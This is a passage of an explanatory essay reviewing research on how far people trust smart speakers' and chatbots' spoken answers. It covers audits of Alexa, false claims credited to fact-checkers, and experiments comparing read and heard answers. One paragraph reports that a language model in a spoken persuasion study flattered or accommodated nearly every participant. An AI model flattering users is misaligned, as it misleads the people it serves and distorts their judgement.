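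But Mahmood and colleagues counted an error when Alexa failed to hear, misheard, could not answer or answered a different question. They did not check whether its answers were true, so a false answer on the right subject would have counted as a success. The 80% therefore applies to breakdowns in conversation. The rate for false facts is probably much lower, but the study did not measure it.

Some errors lie in between. Later in the same conversation, the man asked about the education of Joe Biden's father, also called Joe Biden. Alexa replied that Joe Biden had studied at Syracuse University and the University of Delaware, which is true of the son. The man kept asking, but a less persistent listener could easily have believed that the father went to Syracuse.

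Suppose two assistants each get 12 questions in 100 wrong. The first mishears ten and gives false answers to two, while the second mishears two and gives false answers to ten. If a user catches eight in ten mishearings but only one in ten false facts (the second figure is a guess), they will notice about eight errors from the first assistant and about three from the second. The second will seem far more reliable, though the two are equally accurate, so the user would over-trust it even after learning from every error they noticed.

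The students' explanations in Bilal and Huang's survey fit this pattern fairly well. Those with moderate or low trust mentioned not only incorrect answers but also misunderstood commands, ignored requests and awkward pauses. One student with high trust reasoned that Siri "cannot relay incorrect information" because it has access to the internet, a belief that misheard requests would not correct.

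Halfway through their study, Mahmood and colleagues let people talk to ChatGPT-3.5 through the same speakers. People in only four homes tried it, and 20 of their 64 exchanges went wrong, a smaller share than for ordinary factual questions. Most of the errors involved listening, transcription, or getting the software to start or stop. One woman asked for help falling asleep, got a list of techniques, and could then ask why the room should be dark. The conversation went more smoothly than most with Alexa, but again the researchers did not score whether the advice was correct. If newer assistants such as Alexa+ also misunderstand people less often, users will run into fewer of the failures that used to make them wary, regardless of how accurate the answers are.

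Defenders of the second view can fairly reply that people don't need to catch an assistant in a mistake before they are careful with it. Wardle and colleagues' participants were wary of Alexa on health because health mattered to them and they thought little of its sources. That kind of caution works even when people can't see the errors. But the evidence for it comes mostly from what people said with a researcher beside them. In the 15 homes, people asked Alexa 43 questions about health, about a tenth of all their factual questions. This doesn't show that they believed the answers, but they evidently used the speaker for more than trivia.

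To be cautious in this way, people also have to recognise that a question is serious. Someone who would never ask a smart speaker about a medicine may ask it how long cooked rice keeps, because that sounds like a cooking question, although badly stored rice can cause food poisoning.

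## The view that a single spoken answer leaves little to check

The third view is that people rarely check a spoken answer because checking it takes more effort than comparing answers on a screen. If the person at the fridge wonders whether "three to four days" is right, they have to put down the rice, find a phone and type the question again. A page of results would have shown a second opinion just below the first. Someone who is equally sceptical in both settings may therefore compare answers on a screen but leave a spoken one unchecked in the kitchen. The woman in Pradhan and colleagues' study who meant to check Alexa on her slow computer, but never did, fits this view better than the other two.

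### The bargain in a direct answer

In computer science, a direct answer is a reply that settles a question without further interaction. Direct answers were common on the web before smart speakers, in boxes above the search results that gave a definition or a fact. In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2021) describe them as a late development in search engines, which first listed the sources that matched a query, later became able to recommend a single source, and then began to extract the answer from it. Users seem to prefer direct answers, but the three researchers argue that the drawbacks are greater than one might expect.

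Potthast had already described this tradeoff in a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a research seminar. Users gain speed and convenience, but they accept a risk of error and a "reduced hypothesis space for decision making", which means they have fewer possibilities in mind when they decide what to do. The second drawback arises even when the answer is correct. Someone who asks how to get red wine out of a carpet and hears "use salt" may have good advice, but a list of results might also have included soda water or a warning about wool.

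People seem to know they are making this trade-off, at least when they type. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of 22 people who used web search and a text chatbot, participants said they knew they were accepting possible misinformation or missing sources in exchange for less effort. So they may skip a check because it isn't worth the trouble, rather than because they are sure of the answer.

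Natale and Cooke (2020), in *Browsing with Alexa*, argue that voice assistants give a single answer partly because of the medium, not just because designers chose to, since reading out several answers takes time. A screen can show ten results of 30 words each at once, but reading them aloud at 150 words a minute would take two minutes, and hardly anyone would listen for that long while cooking.

Natale and Cooke also argue that users cannot see how much the assistant has left out. Google's search page shows that there are more results, even if people rarely go past the first page. Google Assistant often gave one answer from Wikipedia to the same keyword, while its marketing suggested it had an answer for everything. Potthast makes a similar point about voice-only systems, which usually give no hint that other answers exist. The journalist James Vlahos, who calls such replies "one-shot answers",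 worries about the power they give to the companies that choose them.

### The cues that speech leaves out

A search page shows rival results, site names and dates. A listener without a screen gets only those the assistant reads out, and can't look back at a sentence that seemed odd. The listener also can't see how the source's page is designed. Design is a weaker cue, since a dishonest site can look professional, but a page covered in adverts for the remedy it recommends should make a reader suspicious.

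Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, compare Alexa to Google's "I'm feeling lucky" button, which skips the list of results and opens the first one. If anything, Alexa gives people less to check, because someone who presses the button still gets a whole page, usually with a name at the top and text around the answer.

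For *Understanding voice‐based information uncertainty*, Brewer (2023) interviewed 30 American adults, aged 18 to 84, using imagined situations in which they needed health information. Without visual cues, they relied on audio cues to judge the information's quality. Some audio cues, such as the name of a source, are useful, but others, such as a confident tone, can mislead. Brewer warns that people may trust spoken information too much, or misinterpret it, when they cannot assess its quality, and suggests adding better audio cues.

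It is less clear how much the visual cues protect people who have them. Participants in *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) often looked beyond the top five results of an ordinary search engine, so some people do use the list. But *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) found that many results for yes-or-no health questions did not answer the question, and concluded that the top answer is usually enough. Even among the pages that did answer, more than one in ten were wrong.

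The results from *Blending Queries and Conversations* fit the third view less well. Across 88 searches, checking an answer in some way had almost no correlation (0.03) with ending up with the right one. This may be because people checked mainly when the question was hard, so checking and mistakes tended to occur together. Still, a results page may make checking easier without making people much more accurate.

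### An audit of Alexa's answers about the news

Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos measured how often Alexa's answers lacked a source. They took 144 topics from Google's list of trending searches and paid online workers to write down how they would ask Alexa about each. From the 2,160 replies they picked four common phrasings that would suit any topic: "What happened to", "What is going on with", "Can you tell me about" and "What is new with".

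Then, each day for two weeks in the autumn of 2019, they took the 20 top trending topics. In a quiet room, a synthetic voice asked an Echo Plus, an Amazon speaker, all four questions about each topic. The 1,112 questions covered athletes, celebrities, films, politics and many other subjects.

Alexa responded to 1,024 questions and understood the topic of 777. Of those 777 replies, 556 were relevant, meaning they concerned the right person or thing. The researchers looked up each relevant reply online and counted it as accurate only if everything in it was true, either now or at some time in the past. They scored separately whether it was still current. Of the 556 relevant replies, 553 were accurate and 522 were up to date, but only half of all the questions got a relevant reply.

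About 60% of the replies had no traceable source. Wikipedia supplied 19% and news organisations just 1.4%, although the questions were about the news. In another 15%, Alexa said only that it could not find the information. Excluding those, about seven in ten replies had no traceable source. It is somewhat unclear which replies these percentages cover. The 2021 paper gives them as shares of the replies to questions Alexa had understood, but an earlier version by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?*, gives the same percentages for all 1,024 replies.

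A listener who believed every relevant reply would have been wrong only three times in 556, so it is hard to call that listener too trusting. But the scoring was generous. When the researchers asked what was going on with the impeachment, while Congress was investigating Donald Trump, Alexa read a Wikipedia passage about calls for impeachment since George Washington's day. This reply counted as relevant, although the researchers classed it as out of date.

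Many of the irrelevant replies were at least easy to spot. Someone had killed a man over a chicken sandwich at a Popeyes restaurant. When the researchers asked Alexa what had happened at Popeyes, it talked about Popeye the cartoon character, an answer a listener could reject without checking another source.

The answer also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked Alexa to tell them about Jeff Sessions, a former US attorney general, it read from Wikipedia. When they asked what was new with him, it found nothing. Someone who heard the second reply might well conclude that there was no news. A search engine would probably have returned a mixture of articles for either wording.

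The audit covered only Alexa on a speaker, which is the clearest case of a single spoken answer. Frehmann, Ziegele and Rosar (2022), in *Alexa, Siri, Google, what do you know about corona?*, asked three assistants about Covid-19 and found that Google Assistant and Siri rarely spoke their answers. They mostly displayed lists of search results, much like a search engine operated by voice. The third view therefore applied much better to some products than to others, even among the older assistants.

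### What users know about the selection

If users can't see that an assistant selects its answers, they should find it hard to explain where the answers come from. For *Algorithm Awareness as an Important Internet Skill* (2021), Gruber, Hargittai and colleagues interviewed 83 people in the United States, Germany, Bosnia, Hungary and Serbia in the summer of 2019. They asked how an assistant comes up with its responses and did not ask directly about algorithms, because mentioning algorithms might have made people think of them.

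Twelve people mentioned algorithms and another seven artificial intelligence. Many others described automatic selection in their own words. A 19-year-old American thought the assistant looks things up online and then "chooses the most popular one", which is a reasonable guess about the older assistants. A 22-year-old Bosnian woman thought the device had the answers stored inside it.

In 75 of the 83 interviews, people expressed uncertainty with phrases such as "maybe" or "I assume". Those who used assistants regularly did not necessarily understand them better than those who didn't. Many drew instead on what they knew of Google Search or Facebook, or on what friends and the news had told them. Sixty of the 83 did not use a voice assistant and more than half had a degree, so the proportions may differ among regular users.

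Natale and Cooke are therefore only partly right that the selection is hidden. Many people know that software picks the answer, but the person at the fridge does not know that the software has just passed over a page with a different figure for rice. Knowing how assistants work might make somebody a little warier of all answers, whereas seeing sources disagree gives them a reason to check the one about rice.

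### One biased answer

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested what happens when the only answer is slanted. They chose an Australian election so that their American participants would be undecided. Participants read short biographies of two candidates for prime minister and said which one they would vote for. Participants then asked a simulated Alexa a question, heard a reply that favoured one candidate, and voted again. After a single question and answer, the vote for the favoured candidate rose by 43.8%. In the control group, it did not change.

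Epstein and colleagues measured that 43.8% increase relative to the votes the candidate had at the start, so it does not mean that 44 people in 100 changed their vote. If 100 undecided voters are evenly split and the favoured candidate's 50 votes rise by 43.8%, the new split is about 72 to 28. A net 22 people in 100 have switched, which is still a lot for one spoken reply.

Only 7 of the 142 people who heard a single slanted answer reported any bias. Other participants asked more questions, and when the researchers didn't disguise the slant, 24% noticed it after four answers and 41% after six. This supports the third view, since people noticed the slant more often when they had several answers to compare.

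Noticing the bias did not reliably protect people, though. After four answers, the favoured candidate's vote rose by 22% among those who had noticed and by 75% among those who hadn't. After six, the figures were 63% and 67%, so noticing made almost no difference. Overall, the vote shifted more as people heard more slanted answers, even though more of them noticed the bias.

Another experiment in the same paper raises a problem for the third view. Participants used a simulated search engine that showed a biased answer in a box above unbiased results, and the favoured candidate's vote still rose by 38.6%. The effect was similar in size to that of the simulated Alexa, though the two should not be compared closely because they come from separate experiments. A ready-made answer seems to persuade people whether or not there are alternatives below it. This fits Potthast's account of direct answers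 better than any argument that applies only to speech.

We can conclude only so much about real elections from this experiment. The participants knew almost nothing about either candidate, so one reply was much of what they had to go on, whereas voters in a real election have party loyalties, years of news and friends who disagree. Epstein and colleagues estimate that biased answers could shift millions of votes in an American election, which goes far beyond what they tested. Their participants may have more in common with people asking everyday factual questions, who often know as little about the subject as these Americans knew about Australian politics. But choosing between two unfamiliar candidates is different from believing a fact, and the participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly.

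### When the named source is misleading

A named source should help, because the listener can judge it and look it up. When Alexa repeated the false claim in 2023 that the 2020 American election was stolen, it cited "less-than-reliable sources", according to Weill (2023) in *Amazon Alexa Told Users the 2020 Election Was Stolen*. A listener who recognised those sources could have discounted the answer. But a year later, Alexa attached the names of reputable fact-checkers to false claims.

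In October 2024, a reader told Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, about an answer from Alexa. The reader had asked whether the recent Northern Lights were natural, and Alexa, citing fullfact.org, said that a research facility in Alaska had generated them. When Full Fact's staff tried other questions, Alexa said that members of parliament could claim £50 for a breakfast, again citing Full Fact. Full Fact had examined both claims and found them false.

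Full Fact could not be certain of the cause, but its explanation is plausible. Almost all of its articles open with two boxes, one for the claim and one for the verdict, and Alexa seems to have read out the claim as the answer. Anyone who opened the page would have seen the verdict too, but people listening to Alexa heard only the false claim, made believable by Full Fact's name.

Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) reports that, in further tests, Alexa also credited false claims to fact-checkers in Australia and the Philippines. Amazon said its systems had pulled these passages out of context and given the wrong answers "a very small number of times", and that it had fixed the errors. In many of Full Fact's tests, Alexa either quoted the fact-check correctly or said it could not help. But VERA Files' *Amazon’s Alexa has been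 attributing false information to fact checkers* reports that after the fix Alexa still said *The Simpsons* had predicted the mpox outbreak, and named the news site Rappler as one of its sources.

These cases involved the older Alexa, and Amazon has not published how many people heard such answers. They show that naming a source aloud helps mainly those who look it up. Someone who only hears a trustworthy name may feel that the answer has already been checked.

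### Whether follow-up questions change this

Assistants built on large language models let the listener ask follow-up questions about an answer. The person at the fridge can ask where the figure for rice comes from, whether other sources disagree, or whether it still applies if the rice stood on the worktop overnight. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos had suggested a similar question for the older Alexa, "Alexa, how do you know that?" The newer assistants may also be able to show more of their sources. Lewandowski (2026) noted in a lecture on the merging of search engines and chatbots that ChatGPT now refers to web sources, and prominently at the end of answers about current events.

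This weakens the third view only somewhat. The listener still has to think of a follow-up question, and will often not learn that sources disagree without asking one. The second reply also comes from the same system as the first, so if the assistant took its figure from an inaccurate page, asking whether it is sure may produce the same figure again unless it runs a new search.

Conversational assistants sometimes repeat false claims, and how often depends heavily on the request. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested voice assistants with 20 false claims. It tried each claim as a neutral question, a leading question and a request for a radio script that presented the falsehood as true. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reports that ChatGPT's voice mode repeated the claims 22% of the time and Google's Gemini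 Live 23%. Most of those failures came from the script requests, where the rates were 50% and 45%, which implies rates of roughly 8% for ChatGPT and 12% for Gemini across the two kinds of question. A person asking in good faith is therefore fairly unlikely to hear one of these falsehoods, but if they do, they still won't have a competing result to compare it with.

In an earlier lecture, Lewandowski (2025) pointed out that generated answers are hard to check because they may differ each time the same question is asked. Older assistants mostly did not have this problem. A figure that changed on the second asking would be a useful warning, but only to somebody who asked twice. The variation also makes complaints harder for outsiders to investigate. Full Fact could follow up its reader's report by asking Alexa similar questions and hearing the same kind of mistake, but an assistant that composes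 its answers might get the question right the next time and leave no trace of what the reader heard.

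## Whether people believe an answer more when they hear it than when they read it

Someone at the fridge could read "three to four days" on a phone instead of hearing it from a speaker. If the phone shows only that sentence, both versions give the same content and no alternative answers. If people still believe the spoken version more, the reason must be speech itself or the feeling that something is answering them. Researchers have tested this mostly with the older Alexa's voice or simulated chatbots, and have generally found that speech makes an answer slightly more credible, mainly when the answer is wrong.

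### The same words, read and heard

Gaiser and Utz ran two nearly identical experiments, with 399 and 398 people living in Germany, whose average age was about 30. They randomly assigned participants to read results from a supposed new search engine or hear them from a supposed new smart speaker, both called Yoursearch. The readers saw six short answers, laid out like search results but shown one at a time, and the listeners heard Alexa's voice read the same six texts. Neither group had anything to compare an answer with, so the third view's explanation, a lack of alternatives, can't account for any difference between the groups.

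Two of the six questions were about health, such as the dangers of e-cigarettes, two were about facts, such as the number of bones in the human body, and two were about what to do in a particular situation. In each pair, one answer was accurate and the other contained something false. For example, the advice on stopping a nosebleed was correct, but the advice on meeting a wolf wrongly included feeding it. Each answer also came with a randomly assigned reputable source, such as a public authority, a weaker one, such as a lifestyle magazine, or no source. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it. Message credibility was the average of the three ratings.

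Hearing an answer instead of reading it raised its average rating by about a fifth of a point in both experiments. Listeners gave the answers an average of 5.66 in the first, compared with 5.44 from readers, and 5.75 in the second, compared with 5.54.

A difference of a fifth of a point is large if nearly everyone gives the same rating, but small if ratings are scattered across the whole scale. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Gaiser and Utz found a *d* of 0.26 in their first experiment and 0.25 in their second. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen listener would give higher ratings than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if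 there were no difference.

Even that may slightly overstate the effect. The calculation seems to use each person's average over six answers, and these averages vary less than single ratings. If it used the spread of single ratings instead, *d* would be nearer 0.17 or 0.18.

### Errors cost less in speech

Most of the difference between listeners and readers came from the inaccurate answers.

| Answers | Read | Heard | Gain from hearing |
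|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, accurate | 5.73 | 5.85 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 1, inaccurate | 5.16 | 5.48 | 0.32 |
| Experiment 2, accurate | 5.84 | 5.94 | 0.10 |
| Experiment 2, inaccurate | 5.24 | 5.56 | 0.32 |

(For accurate answers in the first experiment, the text of the paper gives 5.79 in both forms, which doesn't fit the overall averages. The table uses the values implied by the paper's statistical model, which do fit.)

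Hearing an accurate answer instead of reading it raised its rating by only about a tenth of a point, a difference small enough to be chance. Hearing an inaccurate answer raised its rating by about a third of a point. Listeners still rated inaccurate answers lower than accurate ones, but the gap was about a third smaller than it was among readers. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.37 points for listeners and 0.57 for readers, and in the second it was 0.38 and 0.60.

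Listeners were slightly worse than readers at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so speech did not raise every rating equally. This is a more serious problem than a general increase in trust.

The false answers also scored above 5, whether people read or heard them, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Hearing an answer rather than reading it raised the rating by only a third of a point. These ratings suggest that people are too trusting of short, fluent answers in general, and only slightly more so of spoken ones. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not give them false answers.

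The true and false answers seem to have dealt with different questions, which is a weakness of the design. Part of the apparent drop in belief for false answers may therefore reflect the change of topic, such as from nosebleeds to wolves. But that can't explain why the drop was smaller for listeners, since both groups got the same questions.

In their first experiment, Gaiser and Utz expected people who cared more about a topic to be better at distinguishing true answers from false ones, but people who cared less did better. This is some evidence against the view that people are careful when it matters. Gaiser and Utz suggest that the more interested participants thought they already knew the answer and only skimmed it. However, participants could find a topic relevant without having anything to lose, and a wrong answer in the experiment would not have put them in danger.

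### What the second experiment did not repeat

Gaiser and Utz ran the second experiment to see which results would replicate. The higher credibility of spoken answers and the smaller penalty for errors both did, but two other findings did not.

In the first experiment, people also rated the smart speaker itself as more credible than the search engine, by 5.21 to 4.89. In the second, the gap was smaller, 5.02 to 4.84, and not statistically significant. The evidence that people believe a spoken answer more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they trust the device more.

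The other finding was that listeners rated answers without a source about as highly as answers with a reputable one. This happened in both experiments, so it is fairly solid, but it may not be peculiar to speech. In the first experiment, readers rated unsourced answers lower than well-sourced ones (5.37 against 5.65), while listeners rated them practically the same (5.79 against 5.80). In the second, readers also rated them practically the same (5.58 against 5.60).

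When the answers did name a weak source, both readers and listeners gave them lower ratings. People evidently consider the source when an answer names one, but don't mind when it doesn't. This matters more for speech than for text, because spoken answers are more likely to name no source.

Both experiments used recordings, and participants did not ask the questions themselves. They also gave the answers their full attention, unlike people who are cooking or driving. Gaiser and Utz think listeners at home might be even less critical.

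### Voice or conversation

Unlike a search result, a smart speaker talks and seems to reply. Gaiser and Utz changed both features at once. Christine Anderl and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* by adding a typed chatbot, which replies but does not talk.

Their two experiments had 1,222 participants. Some read short texts on a Wikipedia page, others watched ChatGPT type out the same texts as its replies, and a third group heard the older Alexa speak them. Half the participants in the second experiment got versions without a brand name. Each text had an accurate version and a faulty one, and different people got different versions, so the choice of topics could not explain the results. Some faulty texts contradicted themselves. One correctly advised people to make loud noises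 if they met a wolf, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing them.

In both experiments, people found the texts more credible when they heard them than when they read them on the encyclopedia page, and they were worse at telling accurate versions from faulty ones. In the first experiment, people spotted errors in the typed chatbot's replies about as well as on the encyclopedia page and better than in speech, which suggests that the voice caused the difficulty. In the second, they did worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia page and about as badly as with speech, which suggests that the conversational format did.

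Anderl and colleagues conclude that reading helps people spot errors and conversation hinders them, so people should spot fewer errors with a typed chatbot than with an encyclopedia, but more than with a talking assistant. That is a reasonable reading of the two experiments together, although neither clearly shows the full order.

The size of the effect also varied. In the first experiment, the form of presentation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 3% in the second. The two experiments were very similar, so any single estimate of how much the form matters deserves some caution.

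The design also does not include speech outside a conversation, such as a voice reading an encyclopedia entry aloud, so it is impossible to tell exactly how much of Alexa's advantage came from sound. But participants felt that they were dealing with an intelligent being at least as much when they watched the typed chatbot as when they heard Alexa. If that feeling fully explained Alexa's advantage, they should have found the chatbot's texts at least as credible as Alexa's. In the first experiment they found them less credible, so the voice itself probably adds some credibility.

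Participants reported about the same mental effort in all three forms, so listeners do not seem to have simply been lazier. The 2021 study that Gaiser and Utz cite, a conference talk by Ischen and colleagues, also did not find that people processed less with a voice-based assistant.

Brand names didn't affect the results, so people's opinions of Amazon or Wikipedia don't explain them. When Anderl and colleagues asked how trustworthy the products were in general, people rated online encyclopedias above the chatbot and the voice assistant. Yet they found the same texts less credible on the encyclopedia page. Someone can say they trust Wikipedia more than Alexa and still find a paragraph more convincing when Alexa reads it out.

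The first experiment also gives a rare but limited measure of how often people check answers. Of the 600 participants, 44 admitted to looking the answers up online, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Checking was about equally common in all three groups, so speech did not seem to discourage it. But participants were already using a browser to take the survey, which made checking unusually easy.

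### Adding speech to text

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed all participants the text and also played half of them a voice reading it aloud. This is closer to using a phone assistant that speaks and shows a transcript than to using a smart speaker without a screen.

The 2,165 participants were American adults aged 18 to 90. Each clicked on 20 ready-made questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are or where the world's tallest tree is, and a simulated language model replied. After each reply, they rated how accurate it was and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it against other sources.

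People who also heard the replies rated them as somewhat more accurate, but the effect was small. By the paper's figures, the voice raised the odds of a higher rating by a fifth at most. The result may also be less certain than it looks, because its reported margin of error is far smaller than those for the same comparison in the paper's other two ratings. If the margin were similar to those, the effect would still be statistically significant, but not by much.

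The voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how much risk they saw, or whether they said they would check an answer. The subject of the question did have an effect, with people more inclined to check answers about health and medicines than those about travel and careers, whether or not there was a voice. This supports the view that people are selective about what they check, or at least about what they say they would check. It also suggests that a small rise in credibility does not necessarily lead to less checking.

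Cohn and colleagues also varied the wording, beginning half the replies with "Here's what I found" and half with "Here's what the system found". Using "I" made people rate answers about medicines as more accurate and less risky, but it had the opposite effect on career advice and made no difference across all topics combined. This suggests that a human-like manner is not enough to win belief.

The experiment did not compare true answers with false ones, so it can't show whether errors lowered participants' trust less when they heard the voice. The text stayed on the screen, so participants could reread anything they had missed. Speech still had an effect, which suggests that the difficulty of looking back at a spoken sentence doesn't fully explain it.

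### Typed conversations without a voice

If conversation alone can make errors more believable, the effect should appear in experiments without sound. The evidence is mixed, but more consistent than it first appears.

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found that people rated short texts practically the same whether they appeared in what looked like ChatGPT, Wikipedia or a plain text window. The study showed 606 people texts about subjects such as Canada, malware and the US Senate. The median score for competence, for instance, was between 4.25 and 4.33 out of 5 in all three formats.

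This result does not necessarily contradict those of Anderl and colleagues, because the studies differed in two ways. The more important difference is probably that Huschens and colleagues used texts without major mistakes. In the Tübingen experiments, the form of an answer mattered mainly when the answer was wrong, so with accurate texts a conversational format had no penalty for errors to reduce. Anderl and colleagues also point out that Huschens and colleagues made the conversation less noticeable, since participants saw still images and did not watch the chatbot type.

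A newer experiment, reported in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), supports this explanation. It also used still images, but half of its texts were false. In it, 405 people in Poland saw four health claims as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The true claims, such as that vitamin C does not prevent infections, got nearly the same ratings in every format. The false ones, including a recommendation of urine therapy, scored 2.17 out of 5 in the article, 2.56 in the chatbot conversation and 2.83 in the forum post.

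The gap in credibility between true and false claims was 1 point in the article but only about half a point in the chatbot conversation. Typed conversation thus narrowed the gap by nearly half, at least as much as speech did in Gaiser and Utz's experiments. The studies used different scales and claims, so ranking the two effects would be unwise. Still, they suggest that an assistant's errors can become more believable in conversation even without a voice.

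People found the false claims more credible in a forum post, which appears to come from a person, than in ChatGPT. This is another reason to doubt that people believe such claims because a machine makes them. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero note that the forum username suggested medical expertise, which may account for part of the difference. Frequent chatbot users were no more or less likely to believe the false claims, so familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to reduce belief. However, most participants were women, many were students, and the whole comparison rests on four claims.

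Conversation can also make people more critical. In the restaurant study *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people reacted more strongly when a grade was missing from a conversation than when it was missing from a listing in the style of the review site Yelp. They were also more likely to mention the gap afterwards, especially if they had heard a pause where the grade should have been. When an assistant leaves out its source, there is no pause to mark the omission, and the answer sounds complete.

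### Speech without a conversation

*Language modality influences risk perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023) comes close to the combination missing from the Tübingen work, although its listeners heard a recorded human voice that was not answering anyone. In three experiments, a total of 984 people either read or heard about the advantages and disadvantages of several technologies, then rated how risky and how beneficial each one was from 1 to 9.

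People judged new technologies, such as vaccine strips and a mat for charging devices, more favorably when they heard about them than when they read about them. In the third experiment, listeners rated the risks at 5.79 on average and readers at 6.37. Listeners rated the benefits at 7.07 and readers at 6.67. The benefits outweighed the risks by about 1.3 points for listeners and 0.3 for readers. Listeners were also more favorable than readers in the first two experiments, but by a smaller margin.

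For nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food, it made no difference whether people listened or read, presumably because they already had settled opinions about these. Geipel and colleagues found that speech gave people more positive feelings about the new technologies, which partly accounted for the lower ratings of risk. Listeners did not consistently remember less than readers, so it seems they had not simply forgotten the disadvantages.

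This study measured how favourably people viewed what was described, which is different from whether they believed the description. A person can believe every word about a new drug, including its side effects, and still view it more favourably after hearing the description than after reading it. But the study shows that speech can affect judgement even without a conversation, mainly when the subject is unfamiliar, as it is for many of the questions people ask an assistant.

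### The choice of voice

Gaiser and Utz used only Alexa's voice, which many of their participants may have known. Part of the apparent effect of speech could therefore be an effect of that particular voice.

An experiment with 199 American students suggests that the voice does matter. The students heard computer-generated voices give accurate and inaccurate answers in either an American or a British accent, then rated the information from 1 to 100. Several of the answers were adapted from the German experiments. Accurate answers scored about 12 points higher for accuracy than inaccurate ones when the accent was American, but only about 8 points higher when it was British. The gap was therefore about a third smaller with the British accent, which is roughly the reduction Gaiser and Utz found when they replaced text with speech.

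However, the effect appeared only in students' ratings of how accurate the information was, not in their ratings of how believable or authentic it was. Students who rarely or never used voice assistants rated statements in a British accent as slightly more accurate, by nearly 4 points, while regular users rated both accents alike. Regular users found the voices more trustworthy overall, whatever the accent.

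Americans may associate a British accent with education, and listeners elsewhere have their own associations. The finding is mainly a reason not to treat all speech as alike, since an experiment with one voice can't show how people would respond to the other voices available.

### Conversations with language models

The comparisons with speech so far have used recordings or ready-made questions. People who talk to ChatGPT's voice mode or Alexa+ ask their own questions and can argue with the answers. This could strengthen the effect of conversation, as Anderl and colleagues expect, or weaken it if people question doubtful answers.

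Researchers have begun to study spoken conversations of this kind, mostly to see whether they change opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for one side or the other, or was supposed to avoid steering the conversation. Even in this last condition, people's opinions moved in favour of feminism. The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone to some degree, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far they changed their minds.

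Everyone in that experiment spoke, so it can't show whether speech was more persuasive than text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested both speech and text. A language model changed people's beliefs more than a control conversation did, whether they typed or talked. But only 24 people talked, which is far too few to tell whether speech made the model more or less persuasive, and they also saw a transcript.

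Opinions about feminism also differ from factual beliefs, such as how long rice keeps. People can weigh an argument about values against what they already think, but someone who asks for a fact often has nothing to weigh the answer against. Participants in Epstein and colleagues' election experiment did know very little, but that experiment did not compare speech with text either.

### What the effect means in daily use

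Suppose a household asks an assistant 1,000 factual questions, gets 50 wrong answers, and would believe 40 of those if it read them. For inaccurate answers alone, Gaiser and Utz found that people considered answers more credible when they heard them than when they read them, with a *d* of about 0.24. If people believe an answer once its credibility passes some threshold, and credibility follows a bell curve, a difference of that size would mean the household believes about 43 of the 50 when it hears them.

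Three extra mistaken beliefs in 1,000 questions would be hard to notice. If the company halved the assistant's errors instead, listeners would believe only about 21 or 22 wrong answers. In this example, accuracy matters far more than whether people hear or read the answers.

On the same assumptions, if a million people ask about a medicine and get the same false reply, about 60,000 more would believe it if they heard it than if they read it. Companies therefore have more reason to care about the effect than any one user does.

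The experiments measured how people rated answers, and someone who rates an answer 5.5 out of 7 instead of 5.2, for example, may not behave any differently.

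## Why users worry more about privacy than about accuracy

When researchers ask smart speaker owners what worries them, most talk about being overheard, and few mention being told something false. The most detailed British evidence comes from Ofcom's *Smart speakers research with the public* (2022), which predates the use of large language models in home assistants. Between August and October 2022, a research agency ran a three-week online forum for 100 smart speaker users, who kept a diary for the first week, then answered polls, held discussions and did small tasks such as finding their speaker's privacy settings. The agency also held focus groups with 46 of these users and sent speakers to 15 people who did not own one. It chose the participants for variety, so its counts describe these 100 people and not British owners in general.

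### What Ofcom's participants worried about

The agency showed the 100 users a list of concerns and asked them to pick up to three.

| Concern | Users who picked it |
|---|---|
| Someone listening to private conversations | 67 |
| Companies using their data | 53 |
| The speaker misunderstanding instructions | 38 |
| Services they want not being available | 22 |
| Purchases made without their knowledge | 16 |
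| Inappropriate or harmful content | 5 |
| Not trusting the news it gives them | 5 |
| No concerns | 12 |

Thirteen times as many people picked eavesdropping as picked distrust of the news. That ratio doesn't measure the gap between privacy and accuracy, because the list had no item about wrong answers to factual questions. The item about misunderstanding covers only instructions, such as a request for a song. Ofcom discusses inaccurate results as a frustration of owning a speaker, not as a risk.

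The two items are also worded differently. The eavesdropping item describes something that might happen, while the news item describes a settled opinion. Participants who thought the news was usually right but might occasionally mislead them had no item to tick. Only about half of the participants got news from their speaker.

The 88 users with any concerns could have made 264 choices between them but made only 206, so running out of choices does not fully explain why people left out the news. Most of those who discussed the news considered it trustworthy, at least as far as they trusted any news. They believed it came from broadcasters such as the BBC or Sky, either because the speaker had said so or because they assumed it. One woman thought hers came from the BBC until she asked Alexa, which named the radio station LBC. Only six of the 53 people who got news this way had ever changed the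 provider.

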